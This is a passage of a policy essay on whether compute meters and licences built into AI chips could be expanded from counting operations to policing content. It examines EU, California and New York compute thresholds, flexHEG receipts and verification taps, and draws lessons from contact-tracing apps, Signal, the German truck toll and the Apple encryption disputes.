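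A mechanism that reports only totals would make a customer rule easier to enforce. An operator can understate how many chips it has rented out, and a trustworthy count would make that harder. The government could get the count from the meter and customers' identities from company records, then combine them in a spreadsheet.

The announced threat against data centres that miss the February deadline is restrictions on future exports, which would mainly hurt operators that need to buy more chips. If chips needed renewable licences to run, the government could also stop those already installed by refusing to renew their licences. Foster's planned bill, which would require licences to operate advanced chips, could make this possible.

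The rule is also an example of how controls expand. The bureau calls it "a logical extension of existing controls", much as the Swedish government cited its old surveillance law as a precedent for a broader one. But the bureau announced the change publicly, so the expansion is hardly imperceptible in Koops's sense. People can comment until 19 January 2027, although the rule is already in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) also disclosed that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the bureau to issue it. A technical agency that issued chip licences might likewise have other officials deciding who should get them.

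### Vipra's objection and the cloud-provider reply

Vipra argued in 2024 that hardware controls would be objectionable even if they protected privacy and data security. Much of her argument is about who has power over a chip after it is sold. She sees temporary licences as central to what advocates of hardware controls want, and compares them to the digital locks on films and software. In her account, those locks tied customers to particular sellers, concentrated markets and made some works impossible to preserve. With chips, a government that favoured certain companies could use the controls against their rivals' ordinary business.

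Vipra is also worried about American power over other countries. Because all the most advanced AI chips rely on American technology, the United States could require other countries to accept controls on the chips as a condition of export. Those countries couldn't verify that the United States wasn't making unrestricted chips for itself. Vipra expects them to respond by developing their own chips. The controls would then fail at their original purpose but still give governments and companies more power over the people who use the controlled chips.

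Her argument about licences is correct, and a totals-only design doesn't answer it. The issuer's power comes from the chip's need for permission, so it would be just as great if the chip measured nothing except time. But the argument is much weaker against a fixed cap, because nobody makes decisions about a particular customer after the sale. Her international objection still applies to fixed caps, since a foreign buyer would have to accept a limit chosen in Washington and trust that the chip contained nothing else. Her prediction about rival chip industries is plausible, but it concerns whether the controls would work, not whether officials would abuse them.

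She also says little about the powers that governments would have without hardware controls. Petrie, Aarne and their co-authors raise this point in defence of their flexHEG proposals. A government could already allow only licensed cloud providers to offer large amounts of computing, and make those providers police their customers. If so, a government that wants to control who uses AI chips doesn't need new hardware.

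Recent measures to enforce customer rules work through the people who run data centres. US conditions for some chip exports to China, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, require the recipient to screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. The November rule extends similar duties to data centres around the world. CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reported that Malaysian operators were being advised not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies on an American blacklist. One was Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips.

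Cloud providers can also be more intrusive than a chip licence. They know who their customers are, how they pay and when they log in, and some can see much of what their customers do. Someone who cares mainly about privacy might reasonably prefer a chip that counts clock cycles to a provider ordered to investigate its users.

The reply shows that keeping licences out of chips wouldn't prevent customer rules, but adding them could make those rules easier to enforce. To exclude a customer through the cloud, a government needs many companies to cooperate, some of them in other countries. Those companies can delay, object in public or go to court, and a customer dropped by one provider may find another. With renewable licences, a single office could exclude the customer from every controlled chip at once, and the chips would stay off during any dispute over its right to do so.

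The difference is greatest for organisations that own their chips, because no cloud provider enforces rules on them. To stop a university from using its own cluster today, a government would have to get a court order, cut off the electricity or send people to the building. With renewable licences, it could do this just by leaving the university's device IDs off a list.

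## When totals are not enough for the rule's purpose

The rule that a meter was installed to enforce can itself create pressure to observe more. A government might in good faith install meters that record only totals to enforce a limit on training, then find that the totals don't show who has exceeded it. It would then have an honest reason to want a more revealing mechanism, which critics would find harder to oppose than an obvious power grab.

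The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies to a model, for example, whereas a meter counts the operations of a chip. Imagine two companies that each run 10,000 H100s at 40% of top speed for 30 days. Each chip performs

10^15 × 0.4 × 2.59 × 10^6 ≈ 1.04 × 10^21 FLOP,

so each company's total is about 1.04 × 10^25. Company A trains a single model with 400 billion weights on 4.3 trillion tokens. Company B divides its chips into 1,000 groups of ten, and each group trains a model with 1.3 billion weights on about 1.3 trillion tokens.

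| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per chip | 1.04 × 10^21 | 1.04 × 10^21 |
| FLOP for the company | 1.04 × 10^25 | 1.04 × 10^25 |
| Models trained | 1 | 1,000 |
| FLOP per model | 1.04 × 10^25 | 1.04 × 10^22 |
| Over the EU threshold? | Yes | No, by a factor of almost 1,000 |

Counting the traffic between servers would help, because all of Company A's chips have to exchange gradients while Company B's groups can work alone. A limit on cluster size relies on the same difference, but it restricts how fast someone can train a model, and the law is about the total computation used to develop it.

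### What the laws count

The EU and California thresholds are in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Threshold for a model | Other conditions | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | General-purpose model | Duties apply since August 2025; enforcement began in August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | General-purpose model trained on broad data; extra duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
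| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | Revenue test for large developers | Not yet in force |

According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), California's computation total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. New York's governor signed amendments to the RAISE Act in March, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reported that the final version adopts California's definition of the models it covers. The New York law also defines a large developer by revenue instead of computation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

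None of these is purely a quantity rule. Whether a model is general-purpose depends on content, and a company's revenue is recorded in its accounts. A chip's counter could help only with checking the threshold, and even that would be difficult, as the EU's counting rules show.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to count all the computation that contributes to a model's capabilities before its release. This includes computation used to generate private training data with another model. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the computation used to generate all 100 counts. Developers don't have to count computation used for publicly accessible synthetic data, tests that only measure a model's abilities, or failed experiments whose results they discard.

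Suppose a cluster spends a week generating math practice problems. The work counts toward the legal total if the company trains a model on the problems privately. It needn't count if the problems are publicly accessible, or if the experiment fails and the company throws them away. The chips perform the same operations in each case, and the company may not decide what to do with the results until months later. Even a mechanism that could read all the data at the time couldn't calculate the total without a record of what happened to the data afterwards.

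### Receipts for computation

The main proposal for linking operations to a model is to attach records to results as they move between chips. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) call these records receipts in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, their interim report on flexHEG designs. The logs in *Technical Options*, which list how much work each chip contributed, are a detailed version of the same idea.

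A guarantee processor sends a receipt with each intermediate result, such as a piece of the model's weights, a gradient or a set of activations (the numbers one layer of a model passes to the next). Starting from the finished model, the processors can trace the receipts back to the random numbers that training began with, then add up the operations along the way. The trail would lead through all 10,000 chips for Company A, but through only ten for each of Company B's models.

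A processor could in principle pass receipts along without interpreting the data they describe. But it has to see which results enter and leave each chip, so a counter connected only to the chip's clock is no longer enough. Each further question about the model requires more access:

| Question | What the mechanism has to observe |
|---|---|
| How many operations did this chip perform? | A count |
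| Did these chips work closely together? | A count of the traffic between them |
| How many operations went into this model? | Where each intermediate result came from and where it went |
| Did any earlier computation enter as training data? | The data, or trustworthy records of its origin |
| Did the model pass a safety test? | The model, the test and the result |

The fourth question arises because the count restarts at zero when data comes in from outside. *Technical Options* suggests waiting periods and audits to deal with this. Petrie and colleagues suggest that developers keep verifiable records of their training data for inspection, ideally in a way that preserves privacy.

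Receipts can also support claims that have little to do with totals. Petrie and colleagues suggest using them to show how much data a model learned from, whether its training involved reinforcement learning, or that a set of chips did no AI work in a particular month. Each claim could be useful to an honest developer, but a government that had installed receipts only to count operations would already have most of what it needed to enforce a content rule.

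They also warn that some AI systems consist of loosely connected parts, which makes it hard to tell from the traffic whether a chip is working on a whole model or one component of a larger system. Receipts could then give an exact total for a single component when the rule is meant to cover the whole system.

### The weakening link between computation and capability

Even a perfect count for each model would be useful only if it indicated what the model could do, and better training methods are making it a less reliable indicator. Petrie and colleagues cite work by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, which estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, performance that took 10^25 FLOP would take about 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP three years later, or roughly 23 times less.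 The estimated halving time ranged from five to 14 months, which would make the reduction between about 6 and 150 times. The estimate also predates today's models, so it is only a rough guide to the current pace.

Developers also improve models after the initial training run, particularly with reinforcement learning. The EU and California totals include the compute used for this, but it would be hard to identify with a meter because most reinforcement learning looks like ordinary use of the model.

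The EU total leaves a larger gap because it stops at release and so misses the computing used when people run the model. A model with 100 billion weights needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP to produce each token, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 2 × 10^14 FLOP. Generating ten million tokens to try different approaches to a hard problem takes about 2 × 10^18 FLOP, or 10,000 times as much. This can produce a much better answer, but the model's training total stays the same. The chip's total rises, but it would rise by the same amount if the model gave 1,000-token answers to 10,000 customers.

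In distillation, developers use a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The smaller model's total can greatly understate what it can do. Under the European Commission's guidelines, for instance, developers needn't include the computation used to train the larger model. To deal with this, New York's original RAISE Act also covered models distilled from frontier models if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). New York may have lost this provision when it adopted California's definition, which has no equivalent clause in Orrick's summary.

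Training across distant sites causes a different problem, because the total from one data centre may cover only part of a model's training. The models developers have trained this way so far are much smaller than today's leading ones. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues plan for a future in which such training works at large scale with little loss of efficiency, and conclude that rules on AI development would then have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

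These trends all give regulators a reason to introduce content rules, which examine models directly, when a quantity rule no longer works. Petrie and colleagues call training computation "merely a proxy" for capability and suggest that guarantee processors could pause a training run at a certain total of computation until the model passed an automated test. Chips that run finished models could likewise refuse to run any large model without a receipt showing that it had passed.

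Legislators also expect some expansion. The text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), includes a finding that models behind the frontier may come to pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. The California State Assembly noted in an analysis that the state's Department of Technology may advise on changing which developers the law covers as the technology advances.

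### Setting the threshold low

A regulator could keep the simple meter and set the threshold low enough to allow for these trends. Suppose it wants to restrict whatever 10^25 FLOP can achieve today, and a new chip mechanism takes four years to become widespread. If the computation required halves every eight months, it will fall by a factor of 64 in that time. The threshold would have to be about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Around 150 H100s could reach that in a month, so the rule would apply to some university laboratories and many ordinary companies.

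This avoids adding a sensor, but the rule covers many more people. Koops would probably not call that function creep, since it is a change in degree, not in kind. The people affected might reasonably care less about the definition than about needing permission for work that didn't require it before.

There are also reasons to raise the threshold. Ansari reports that the computation used to train frontier models has doubled roughly every six months, and mentions a recommendation to raise the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP. If the aim is to cover only the most advanced models, and the trend continues, the threshold should rise 256-fold in four years, from 10^25 to about 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP. That is more than 16,000 times the figure for a regulator worried about a fixed level of danger.

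The right threshold depends on the rule's purpose. The EU's law points towards a threshold that moves with the frontier, because it defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. There is a stronger case for fixing a limit on dangerous biological knowledge, since a model doesn't become less dangerous when a more capable one appears. A low threshold makes sense for a short emergency measure or for a danger that depends on large clusters, but it would become either too weak or very broad as a permanent substitute for examining models.

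### Declarations and inspections

Regulators can also have people report the missing information, as the EU already does. A developer there estimates the computation used for each model to within 30%, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. One permitted method is to multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the time they ran and the share of that speed they achieved.

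Totals-only meters would be useful here because a company's total is an upper limit on the computing it could have put into any one model. If all the chips a company has ever used have performed a total of 6 × 10^24 FLOP, it can't have put 10^25 into a model of its own. It would also have to declare any existing model it started from, because the earlier work counts. About 800 H100s running at 40% of top speed would take a full year to reach the EU threshold. Regulators could therefore clear most small developers without asking what they were computing, and require declarations only from the rest. This would work less well for Company B, but it could settle the matter by showing an inspector its list of models.

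Inspectors can handle exceptions that a meter can't, such as by asking whether a developer published its synthetic data or whether a model is general-purpose. They can also test a model to judge its abilities. The EU's law lets the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, so a model that stays below that threshold through distillation or better training methods isn't automatically exempt.

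Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their availability and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reported that the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

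Inspections do involve content, and officials can abuse them. But each one takes staff and time, and the developer knows it is happening. A regulator with 50 inspectors can't examine every training run in Europe, whereas a content rule in firmware could apply to all of them at once. For domestic rules, ordinary legal duties backed by a meter are probably enough.

A dishonest developer can still leave a model out of its declaration. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical way to check them. Baker and colleagues suggest whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, which need no new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Such measures are least reliable between rival states, where a government might help its companies hide their work.

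### Verification equipment outside the chip

For agreements between rivals, several researchers would put the more revealing equipment in the data centre rather than in the chip. Two of the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues describe use external devices: network taps, which copy the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power. Harack and colleagues think such equipment could be ready after as little as several months of concentrated work, because it can use older manufacturing methods and both sides can help to build or inspect it. New mechanisms inside AI chips would take years, and inspectors can't check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

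Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that total training FLOP and the split between training and use are not enough to catch a state that is cheating. He wants evidence that can identify every piece of AI work. His system would collect it in these steps:

1. A splitter copies the traffic entering and leaving a group of servers to a network tap. The tap's fixed circuits calculate hashes of the traffic without interpreting it.
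2. The hashes go to the other state. The data centre's owner keeps the full data, or a way to reproduce it.
3. Later, the other state chooses some of the hashes at random, and the owner loads the matching data into an isolated computer system inside the data centre.
4. Each state's own computers in that system check the data against the hashes, repeat the work and test it against the agreed rules.
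5. If the computers agree, the system releases a short result. The underlying data stays in the building.

With random sampling, the system can leave most of the data unread. If one job in a thousand broke the rules, checking 3,000 jobs at random would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation, whether the data centre had run a million jobs or a billion.

Keeping this equipment outside the chip limits scope expansion in some ways. A laboratory with a few dozen chips would have no tap, and Baker and colleagues would limit verification to the use of thousands of chips for several months. If an agreement ended, the owner could remove the equipment and keep the chips. A passive tap also can't stop a computation. Baker and colleagues advise particular care with devices that can enforce rules as well as check them, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

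The worry about content rules still fully applies inside the monitored data centres, though. Cankaya's examples include a list of approved models and a list of forbidden uses. He wants officials to be able to change the screening program without new hardware, and to run new programs on old records. Officials could then search for work that was acceptable at the time, as they could with a guarantee processor's stored logs. The equipment could also be ready in months, which would remove much of the delay that makes leaving a sensor out of a chip a valuable safeguard.

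The safeguards depend on two states that distrust each other. Each can block the release of information, so neither can easily expand the system alone. But Cankaya treats a government and all its domestic companies as a single party. That is reasonable for a treaty, though it leaves the companies with no protection from their own government. The government has the full records on its territory and could demand them for a purpose the other state never agreed to.

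External verification therefore mostly moves the risk from every chip to a smaller number of large data centres, which is an improvement for everyone outside them. A totals-only chip would do little to protect the companies inside those data centres from a content rule, because the tap beside the chip would already have collected the content.

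## Legal demands on systems that hold little information

A government can use a disclosure order to demand existing records from whoever holds them. A meter that records only totals should leave officials with little to demand this way. They can also use a redesign order, which requires a company to change its system or to keep the system able to collect certain data.

No totals-only meter in an AI chip has faced either, because none is in use yet, so the evidence has to come from other systems. Contact-tracing systems from the COVID-19 pandemic are useful for comparison because, within about a year, governments adopted several that did roughly the same job but left very different records.

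### Singapore's TraceTogether

Singapore launched TraceTogether in March 2020 as a phone app and later added a wearable token. Devices near each other exchanged temporary codes over Bluetooth and stored the ones they received. When someone tested positive, they uploaded their stored codes to the health ministry, which could identify the people behind them. The government therefore held lists of who had been near whom.

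In June 2020 Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge, said that officials would use TraceTogether data only for contact tracing. On 4 January 2021 a home affairs minister, Tan (2021), contradicted him in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, telling Parliament that the police could obtain any data, including TraceTogether's, for criminal investigations under the Criminal Procedure Code. Asia Law Network's *Why is everyone suddenly buzzing about TraceTogether?* explains that an officer who considers data "necessary or desirable" for an investigation can demand a copy from anyone who appears able to access it.

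The police had held this power all along, and neither the app nor the law had changed. The Criminal Procedure Code (CPC) contained no exception for contact tracing. Balakrishnan said the next day that he "had not thought of the CPC" when he gave his assurance, the news site Mothership (2021) reported. In a speech published by the Workers' Party (2021), an opposition MP pointed out that several ministers had given the same blanket assurance since at least mid-2020.

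According to Tan (2021), in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, the police had asked for the data once, while investigating a murder from May 2020, but got nothing because the suspect hadn't installed the app.

The government admitted its error and rushed through a law to limit the damage. MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021), a statement from the ministry for digital affairs, explains that police could now use the data only for seven categories of serious offence, such as terrorism, kidnapping and rape. This restriction overrode every other law, and an official who broke it risked a fine of up to $20,000 and two years in prison. Agencies also had to delete the data once the pandemic was over. Before the bill passed, various MPs asked for more offences to be added to the list, including molestation. Tan agreed that the data would help to solve those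 crimes but refused, calling the decision a "very tough balancing act".

### Luca and the Mainz police

German restaurants had to record their guests' contact details, at first on paper, so that health offices could trace infections. The police soon sought to use these lists. Niedernhuber (2020) argued that police use was unlawful because no statute allowed it specifically enough. In October 2020, the federal government (Bundesregierung) said in *Erfahrungen mit der Corona-Warn-App*, its reply to a parliamentary question, that it had no plans to discuss exempting the lists from police access. A month later, the legislature banned all uses of the lists other than contact tracing.

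Luca was a private app that guests used instead of paper to record their visits to venues. They entered their details, scanned a code when they arrived and logged out when they left. According to DW's *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app* (2022), the data stayed encrypted unless both the venue and the local health office agreed to unlock them.

On 29 November 2021, a man fell outside a restaurant in Mainz and suffered a serious head injury, from which he later died. Police looking for witnesses asked the health office for the guests' details. The health office got the data of 21 people from the operator of Luca, a Covid tracing app, and passed it to the police, who contacted them. *Germany's Covid tracing app data used illegally by police* (Murphy, 2022) cites reports that the health office simulated an infection at the restaurant to get the data.

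The encryption worked as designed. The operator told DW that police often asked it for data and that it routinely refused, but the system was built to answer queries from health offices. Splitting control between two parties protects data only if at least one of them recognises a request it should refuse and is willing to refuse it. The same would apply to chip licences that need several signatures.

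The state's data protection commissioner thought the law clearly barred prosecutors from using contact data from the Luca app. In LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz's *Nach Erhebung und Nutzung von Kontaktdaten aus der LUCA-App durch die Staatsanwaltschaft* (2022), he cited the statutory ban on other uses and noted that the authorities involved had already conceded their mistake. The chief prosecutor's office in Koblenz then reviewed the case and concluded that the access was lawful, according to a March report to the state parliament by the Ministerium der Justiz Rheinland-Pfalz (2022), the state's justice ministry. The minister would explain the reasoning only behind closed doors.

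The same review covered four cases in which investigators had used paper lists after the ban. The office approved three, two of attempted manslaughter and one of suspected gang theft, because it thought the seriousness of the crimes outweighed the guests' privacy. It objected to the fourth, in which a guest had sexually insulted a waitress. The prosecutors treated the legislature's ban on every other use as a ban on using the data for minor offences.

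### The Corona-Warn-App

Germany's federal government had its own app, which held much less. Rehak and Kühne (2022), in *The processing goes far beyond "the app"*, describe how it worked:

1. Phones near each other exchanged codes that changed regularly, and each phone kept the codes it had sent and received for 14 days.
2. A user who tested positive could upload the codes their own phone had sent, but not the ones it had received.
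3. Every other phone regularly downloaded the list of uploaded codes and looked for matches itself.
4. If a phone found a match and calculated that the risk was high enough, it warned its owner.

The server never received data on who had met whom or who had been warned. When members of parliament asked how many people the app had warned, the German government replied that it could not say, because the app was designed to collect little data. The server's operator would have given much the same reply to a disclosure order.

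However, there is no well-documented case of the police sending such a demand, so the design never faced the test that Luca's failed. The information also still existed on millions of phones. *Der strafprozessuale Zugriff auf Handy-Daten und Gästelisten in Zeiten der Pandemie* (Schachtner, 2021) treats police access to the codes on a phone as a separate intrusion that needs its own legal basis. Seizing phones one at a time is much slower than copying a database, and the owners tend to notice.

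Rehak and Kühne also found weak points on the server side. An uploading phone revealed its IP address, so the operator could have linked an infection to a person unless it stripped the address out. The operator, a federal health institute, also decided what the app did, and users couldn't configure anything. Rehak and Kühne compare this arrangement to digital rights management, and Vipra makes the same comparison for chip licences.

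Van Basshuysen and White (2021) argue in *Mit Kontaktdaten gegen die Pandemie* that the app could have been more effective against the pandemic if it had stored pseudonymous codes centrally instead of holding so little information. Singapore's government credited its own tools with cutting the average contact tracing time from four days to under a day and a half.

### What else was different

Across the three systems, the police got less from those that held less information. But the systems differed in many other ways, so holding less may not be the reason.

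| | TraceTogether | Luca | Corona-Warn-App |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data held centrally | Contacts of infected users, traceable to people | Encrypted names, contact details, venues and times | Changing codes of infected users |
| Operator | Government | Private company, working with health offices | Federal health institute |
| Law on police use | General police power, then seven serious offences from February 2021 | Ban on all other uses | No special statute |
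| Take-up | Over 80% of the population by February 2021 | Guests at participating venues | Over 19 million downloads by October 2020 |
| Known police requests | One, with no useful result | Frequent, with one known success in Rhineland-Palatinate | None well documented |

The most important difference may be how well the data suited an investigation. The Mainz police wanted a list of everyone at one restaurant on one evening, which is what Luca recorded. The Corona-Warn-App's Bluetooth codes carried no location, so they would have been a poor way to find those guests even if the government had stored every code on its own server. Take-up also matters, because investigators have less reason to seek a list that omits most people, and nineteen million downloads is less than a quarter of Germany's population.

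The two German apps are still worth comparing because they operated under the same constitution, with the same press and during the same emergency. The law alone can't explain why their results differed, because the app that leaked was the one with the explicit statutory ban. This modestly supports limiting what a system holds, but it isn't proof, since nobody seems to have put the Corona-Warn-App under serious pressure.

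### Signal and the truck toll

The messaging app Signal publishes legal demands it has received, along with its responses. In 2016 a federal grand jury in Virginia subpoenaed information about two phone numbers, including names, addresses, payment details, internet addresses and linked accounts. One number had no Signal account. For the other, Signal supplied the time the user registered and the date they last connected, which was all it had. A grand jury in California received the same two items in 2021.

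Signal obeyed the law both times, and the investigators learned almost nothing. These two cases are the best evidence that a disclosure order can't extract information a system doesn't hold. Investigators can still look elsewhere, for example by seizing a phone or asking the other person in the conversation.

Germany's motorway toll for trucks relies on law instead to limit how its data is used. Since 2005 most trucks have carried a unit that uses satellite positioning to work out which stretches of road they drive on, so the operator knows where a particular truck was and when. The original toll law limited the data to toll purposes. In 2003, before charging began, a local court in Gummersbach ordered the disclosure of data about a stolen truck anyway. Parliament responded by adding an explicit ban on transferring, using or seizing the data under any other law.

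The new wording held in 2006, when a regional court in Magdeburg refused prosecutors the data. Wolfgang Schäuble, then interior minister, had called for police access in 2005, and the head of the federal criminal police later did the same during the hunt for a truck driver who was shooting at other vehicles on the motorway. Parliament did not grant it. Investigators caught the driver in 2013 by setting up their own number-plate readers and comparing the results with phone records.

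A statute can therefore protect data for years, even when most people would probably sympathise with the police. The toll law may have worked better than the ban on using contact data because it explicitly rules out seizure, which leaves prosecutors less room to weigh competing interests. But it protected only one set of records, so the police were free to install another sensor and did so.

These five cases can show that a route exists or that a safeguard can hold, but they are too few to give a failure rate, and they are not a random sample. People know about Mainz because it became a scandal. When members of state parliaments asked about similar cases elsewhere, Berlin's interior department replied in *Datenabfragen durch Sicherheitsbehörden bei Luca-App-Betreibern und Gesundheitsämtern* (2022) that it kept no statistics on such requests. Bavaria's police forces knew of no Luca cases,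 but the Bayerisches Staatsministerium des Innern said in *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 25.01.2022* (2022) that a proper check would have meant going through police files by hand. There is also a bias in the other direction, because police who know that a system is nearly empty may never ask for its data.

### Apple and the FBI

An investigator who finds that a system doesn't hold the information they want can try to have the system changed. In February 2016, a federal magistrate in California ordered Apple to help the FBI get into an iPhone that belonged to the employer of one of the San Bernardino attackers, who had killed 14 people. Apple had already handed over the backups it held, but the rest of the data was on the phone, behind a passcode Apple didn't know.

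The phone's software could erase the data after ten wrong passcode guesses, and it imposed growing delays between attempts. The order, based on the All Writs Act of 1789, required Apple to write a version of the software without those protections that would also accept guesses from a computer. The FBI couldn't write this version itself because the phone would run only software signed by Apple.

One delay would have remained. Checking a passcode involved a calculation tied to a secret key inside the phone's processor, and it took about 80 milliseconds. A four-digit code has 10,000 possibilities, so trying them all would have taken at most

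10,000 × 0.08 = 800 seconds,

or just over 13 minutes. A six-digit code would have taken up to 22 hours. Apple could sign away the protections in its software, but not the one that depended on the hardware. Unfortunately for the phone's security, the hardware protection on its own was worth only 13 minutes.

Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten people two to four weeks. It refused, arguing that the government had no power to make it write software that undermined its own security. In a drug case in Brooklyn, another magistrate agreed that the act didn't reach that far. The California dispute ended without a ruling in March, when the FBI got into the phone with outside help, so American courts never settled the question.

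### Britain's order on encrypted backups

British law is more explicit. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, ministers can serve a company with a technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain the ability to help with investigations. The notice ensures that the company can provide data under a later warrant, but doesn't itself give the government anyone's data.

The British government served Apple with an encryption notice concerning Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the encryption keys for a user's iCloud data only on the user's own devices, so Apple can't read the data even if a warrant requires it. In February 2025, Apple withdrew the feature in Britain. The notice remains secret, but Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, concluded that the withdrawal appeared to be enough to comply.

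American politicians objected strongly, and the British government later narrowed its demand to users in Britain. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that Apple had gone back to court to challenge the new version. On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal confirmed that a notice existed, after officials had refused to do so for almost two years. The tribunal hasn't decided whether the notice is lawful, and a hearing should follow in the first half of 2027. Users outside Britain could still turn the feature on as of 21 November, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), a report from the anoni.net community.

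A government spokesperson told Martin that a judge can authorise a search of a criminal's home or car and that the online world is no different. On this view, elected governments and judges should decide what the state can reach, rather than technology companies through their designs. The same objection could be made to a totals-only chip, which is meant to constrain governments that voters haven't elected yet. The reply is that a later government can still add a sensor if it does so openly and waits for the hardware, but this reply is weaker if the order can be secret.

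### What carries over to chips

A disclosure order aimed at a totals-only meter should yield little, as subpoenas to Signal have, because the meter holds counts and perhaps a device ID, but no weights or prompts. If the counts are too coarse to reveal activity the way smart meter readings can, limiting what the meter observes prevents such orders from obtaining content.

Holding little information closes this route only at the meter, however. Signal could hand over little because the whole service held little, whereas an AI chip is surrounded by cloud accounts, sales records, licence applications and maintenance logs. Some of the guests in Mainz presumably had the Corona-Warn-App on their phones that evening, but it didn't protect them because Luca had their names. Similarly, a meter that records little does little for a customer if the cloud provider can supply the data instead, so this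 route stays open for customer rules.

How hard it is to comply with a redesign order depends on where the limit is. If the limit is in a guarantee processor's code, a government needs only a few engineers and the manufacturer's signature, as the FBI did with Apple. If the meter has no connection to the data, a signed code change can't add one. Ansari estimated that developing a new on-chip mechanism would take 18 months to four years, while Apple estimated two to four weeks for the work the FBI wanted. A missing connection therefore greatly delays compliance, but it can't prevent an order that applies to later hardware.

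The British case suggests two ways this delay could be less useful than it seems. First, a government could forbid a manufacturer to remove an ability its chips already have, so a totals-only design would be much safer if chips had it from the start. Second, a government could keep its demand secret. Martin noted that the Washington Post broke the news of the British notice, and Apple's customers could then see that a feature had gone. An extra wire inside a processor would be much harder to notice, which makes inspections of randomly chosen chips more important.

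Because the chip industry is so small, one order to Nvidia could affect most of the world's AI chips, while an order to Luca's operator affected one app. But a dominant company can also refuse. Germany originally planned to store contact data centrally, then switched to a more private design. In the questions that prompted the Bundesregierung's *Möglicher Datenmissbrauch bei Corona-Kontaktlisten durch Strafverfolgungsbehörden* (2020), opposition politicians attributed the switch partly to a lack of technical support from Apple and Google, whose software ran on nearly every phone.

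Nvidia is in a weaker position than Apple to resist such a demand, because it needs American export licences for many of its foreign sales. The FBI had to find a statute and persuade a judge, but the US government could make a new sensor a condition of permission to export, and American law exempts most export-control decisions from ordinary court review. A company can refuse such a condition only by giving up the sales. Apple also had the US government's support against the British government. If the US government made the demand, the resistance would have to come from foreign buyers, who could threaten to buy other chips but might not have good alternatives.

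The people affected also differ. Most Singaporeans carried TraceTogether, so a broken promise about it became a national controversy within days. AI chips belong mainly to companies, and few voters will ever know which meter is in the data centre that runs the AI they use. The law also protects companies less than individuals. Germany's courts derived the right that Schachtner discusses, control over one's personal data, from guarantees of individual dignity and freedom, and American companies can't invoke the privilege against self-incrimination. Large companies do have lawyers, trade secrets worth defending and the money for a long case. A start-up or a university laboratory that rents a few hundred chips may lack both public sympathy and the money that Apple can spend on lawyers.

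## Adding observation later through updates and new chips

Whether the manufacturer cooperates willingly or is forced to, a government still has to get the ability to observe more into the chips. It can have the manufacturer update the firmware on chips that customers already own, which may take only weeks. Or it can require sensors that observe more in the next generation and wait for data centres to buy those chips.

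### What an update can reach

A firmware update is a file of new instructions, which the chip runs only if the file has a valid signature. The new version can use any sensor that the designers connected to the processor it runs on, even if the old version didn't use it, but it can't connect the processor to other sensors.

A meter that receives only a clock signal can count only clock cycles, whatever firmware it runs. Unless the reporting interval is built into the circuit, an update could still make the meter report every second instead of every month, which might be enough to reveal that a chip is training a model. A guarantee processor's interlock already gives it everything that enters the chip, so an update could reveal far more by switching the processor from counting operations to searching the training data.

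The people developing flexHEG intend this reach. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo inviting others to work on the idea, calls for a mechanism that gives decision-makers as much flexibility as possible "without retooling the hardware". Designers would therefore connect the processor from the start to whatever a future rule might need, including the chip's instructions, its performance counters, messages from other guarantee processors and a tamper-proof clock. The list also includes geolocation as an option, although one of the scheme's advertised advantages is that it can do without it. A totals-only design, by contrast, is meant to require anyone who wants a new kind of rule to retool the hardware.

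An owner who dislikes an update might not install it. Petrie and colleagues explain that manufacturers normally publish signed updates and let customers decide when to install them. This is good enough if the processor only issues certificates, since each certificate can state which version of the rules it refers to, but not if a regulator wants every chip to obey a new rule.

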